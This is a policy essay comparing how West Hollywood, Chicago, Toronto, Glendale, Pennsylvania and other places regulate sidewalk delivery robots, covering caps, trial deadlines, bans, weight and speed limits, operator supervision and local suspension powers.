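City rules for delivery robots differ mainly in how much information officials get and how easily they can intervene.

| City | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| West Hollywood | Monthly reports, and data for evaluating the trial | Robots beyond an adjustable cap, initially 40; deliveries between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. |
| Chicago | Monthly company reports and residents' complaints | Robots in particular areas; the whole trial, which ends in May 2027 unless the council renews it |
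| Toronto | No local deliveries to observe | All robots on pavements, since 2021 |

If complaints rise, West Hollywood can lower the cap without closing the service. Chicago's end date is a stronger safeguard than it looks, because the companies need a vote to continue and the city doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong. But a deadline is poorly suited to a problem that appears a year earlier. The trial has also grown. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that Serve now operates in 15 of the city's wards, and each new restaurant makes the trial harder to end.

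Glendale's new scheme combines several of these controls. In September 2026 the city approved a one-year trial in which two companies can operate 30 robots each once they have signed agreements. The city will be able to cancel an agreement at 30 days' notice without giving a reason. This helps with problems that develop slowly, but the agreements should also allow same-day suspension for sudden hazards.

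Toronto's ban gives residents complete protection from pavement robots without requiring city staff to analyse monthly reports. In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets wants a similar ban as trials spread in London and elsewhere, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). A ban gives up any benefits the robots might bring to housebound people, and it produces no local evidence that could justify lifting it. But a city can learn from trials elsewhere and has no duty to host its own. For a place with narrow pavements and few inspectors, a ban may well be better than a permit that nobody enforces.

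### Local control or uniform rules

Companies reasonably complain that rules differ from city to city. Los Angeles permits semi-autonomous and fully autonomous delivery robots, while in neighbouring Santa Monica, the programme described in the city's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines them as devices whose movements a human operator actively controls. A robot that drives itself from Los Angeles into Santa Monica seems to fall outside that definition. Pelikan and colleagues found that each municipality appears to develop its strategy almost from scratch, which wastes effort and makes incident figures from different cities hard to compare.

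Pennsylvania chose uniform rules. Its 2020 law lets delivery robots weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) and travel at 12 miles per hour on pavements, three or four times walking speed. West Hollywood's limits are 220 pounds and 10 miles per hour. Energy of motion rises with weight and with the square of speed, so a robot at Pennsylvania's limits has this many times the energy of one at West Hollywood's:

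(550 ÷ 220) × (12 ÷ 10)² = 3.6

Before the law passed, the Pennsylvania Municipal League (2020) objected that only a municipality knows whether its streets are ready for the robots. The law, as published in Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020), still lets a municipality prohibit the robots on a road or pavement if it consults the operator and then determines that they would be a hazard there. This power would suit a pavement that is obviously too narrow, but it is less suitable when the council suspects a problem and the company has the data.

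The state also loosens its supervision over time. For the first 180 days, an operator has to stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. After that, the robot automatically moves to remote monitoring unless the company agrees to wait. A robot that has spent six months in a quiet suburb therefore gets the same freedom as one that has spent six months in central Philadelphia, regardless of how many people it has hit. A better rule would require a set number of hours on similar streets and a review of incidents.

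Braking tests, identification numbers and the format of incident reports should be the same everywhere. Local councils should decide where and when robots may operate and how many there can be, because they know which pavements get crowded when school ends. They should also be able to suspend robots quickly without first proving a defect, as California's DMV did when it kept Waymo off freeways but let it continue on city streets.

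Local authorities can misuse their power over robots, for instance to protect a favoured company or to punish one for an unpopular but harmless service. A right of appeal would help, provided the robots stay off the disputed street during the appeal, because a few weeks of lost deliveries would do less harm than a pedestrian's broken hip.
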